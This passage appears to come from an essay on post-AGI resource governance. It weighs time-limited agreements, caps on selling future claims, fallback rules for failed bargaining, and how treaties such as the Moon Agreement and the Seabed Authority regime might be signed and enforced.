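MacAskill favours reauthorisation clauses, which might set a 20-year limit. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers a first deal that covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. Either rule would make it harder for an interim division to last by default.

MacAskill also mentions measuring the period by the amount of computation people have done, since a year could bring far more change after AGI. Suppose a law is meant to last for 20 years' worth of computation at today's rate. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If computation grew that fast, the law would expire in about two years and eight months. The companies with the most chips could bring the date forward by using them more.

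As with short-term deals between great powers, everyone would have a reason to race for a stronger position before the next round. The rule for what happens if they fail to agree may therefore matter more than the date of that round. A law that simply expires favours whoever does best without it. If everything lapses and A and B return to anarchy, they bargain from 10 and 2 units and end up with 15 and 7. If an automatic rule instead gives them 6 units each until they reach a new agreement, they end up with 11 each.

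Temporary titles also discourage long-term investment. A company might not build a power station that would last 40 years if it could lose the site after 20, unless the rules entitled it to compensation for the station.

### Caps on what anyone may stake

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a cap on the share of future resources that any party may own and a cap on the share of their own claim to those resources that people may trade away early. It gives 10% as an example for the second cap.

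Suppose 100 people each have one claim to a star. With no cap on sales, one buyer could acquire all 100 claims if the other 99 people are desperate or badly informed. If people may sell only 10% of their claims, the buyer ends up with at most 10.9, and most of the division is still open when people understand it better. But the cap does not affect anyone's existing wealth or help people who were never given a claim. A limit on ownership would restrain the rich more directly, though a company might get around it by spreading its claims among subsidiaries.

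Caps also block some sensible deals. Bob, who would give Annie 30 of his 100 units if the world became rich, could give only 10. Caps may do less harm to deals between great powers. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units, and a cap allows the winner to promise the loser only 1,000. With the paper's logarithmic utility, this deal is worth as much to each side as 3,000 guaranteed units, while the gamble without a deal is worth only 100. Both would therefore gain a lot even from a tightly capped deal, although the winner would still have nine times as much as the loser.

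### Who agrees to the interim rules

A has the same reason to resist these rules as it has to resist a more equal division. If A can predict that a guaranteed minimum will change the final agreement from 15 and 7 to 12 and 10, it will treat accepting the minimum as giving up 3 units. The parties' power in bargaining over the interim rules will come from the same holdings that those rules are supposed to make less important.

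A may agree anyway if it cannot tell how much it will lose under a rule, or if the same treaty gives it something it wants, as happened in Antarctica. It may also agree because others control something it needs. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could make their supplies to the chip industry conditional on a standstill or a trust. But that would give them a large say in the rules, which they might not use to help Malawi.

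MacAskill's idea of rules that take effect only after the space economy reaches a certain size would make it easier for A to sign. The Moon Agreement already works somewhat like this, because its members don't have to create a sharing regime until exploitation is nearly feasible. But a member can leave with a year's notice, as Saudi Arabia did. A country could belong to the agreement for decades while giving up almost nothing, then leave when its first mine was nearly ready. That country would probably also be the first to know that mining was about to become feasible.

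Enforcement depends on what A still needs from the others. The Seabed Authority has no navy, but its members can refuse to recognise an American mining title or to buy the metal. The Metals Company has tested processing its nodules at a smelter in Japan, a member of the Authority, so the Japanese government has some influence over the company. A company with its own smelters, robots and customers would have much less to fear from such refusals.

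Some of the rules rely on A's restraint more than others do. To break a standstill, A only has to keep digging, and to break a trust, it only has to stop paying in. But if B already has its own power stations and chips, A would have to start a fight to take them, though after AGI it might be strong enough to succeed.
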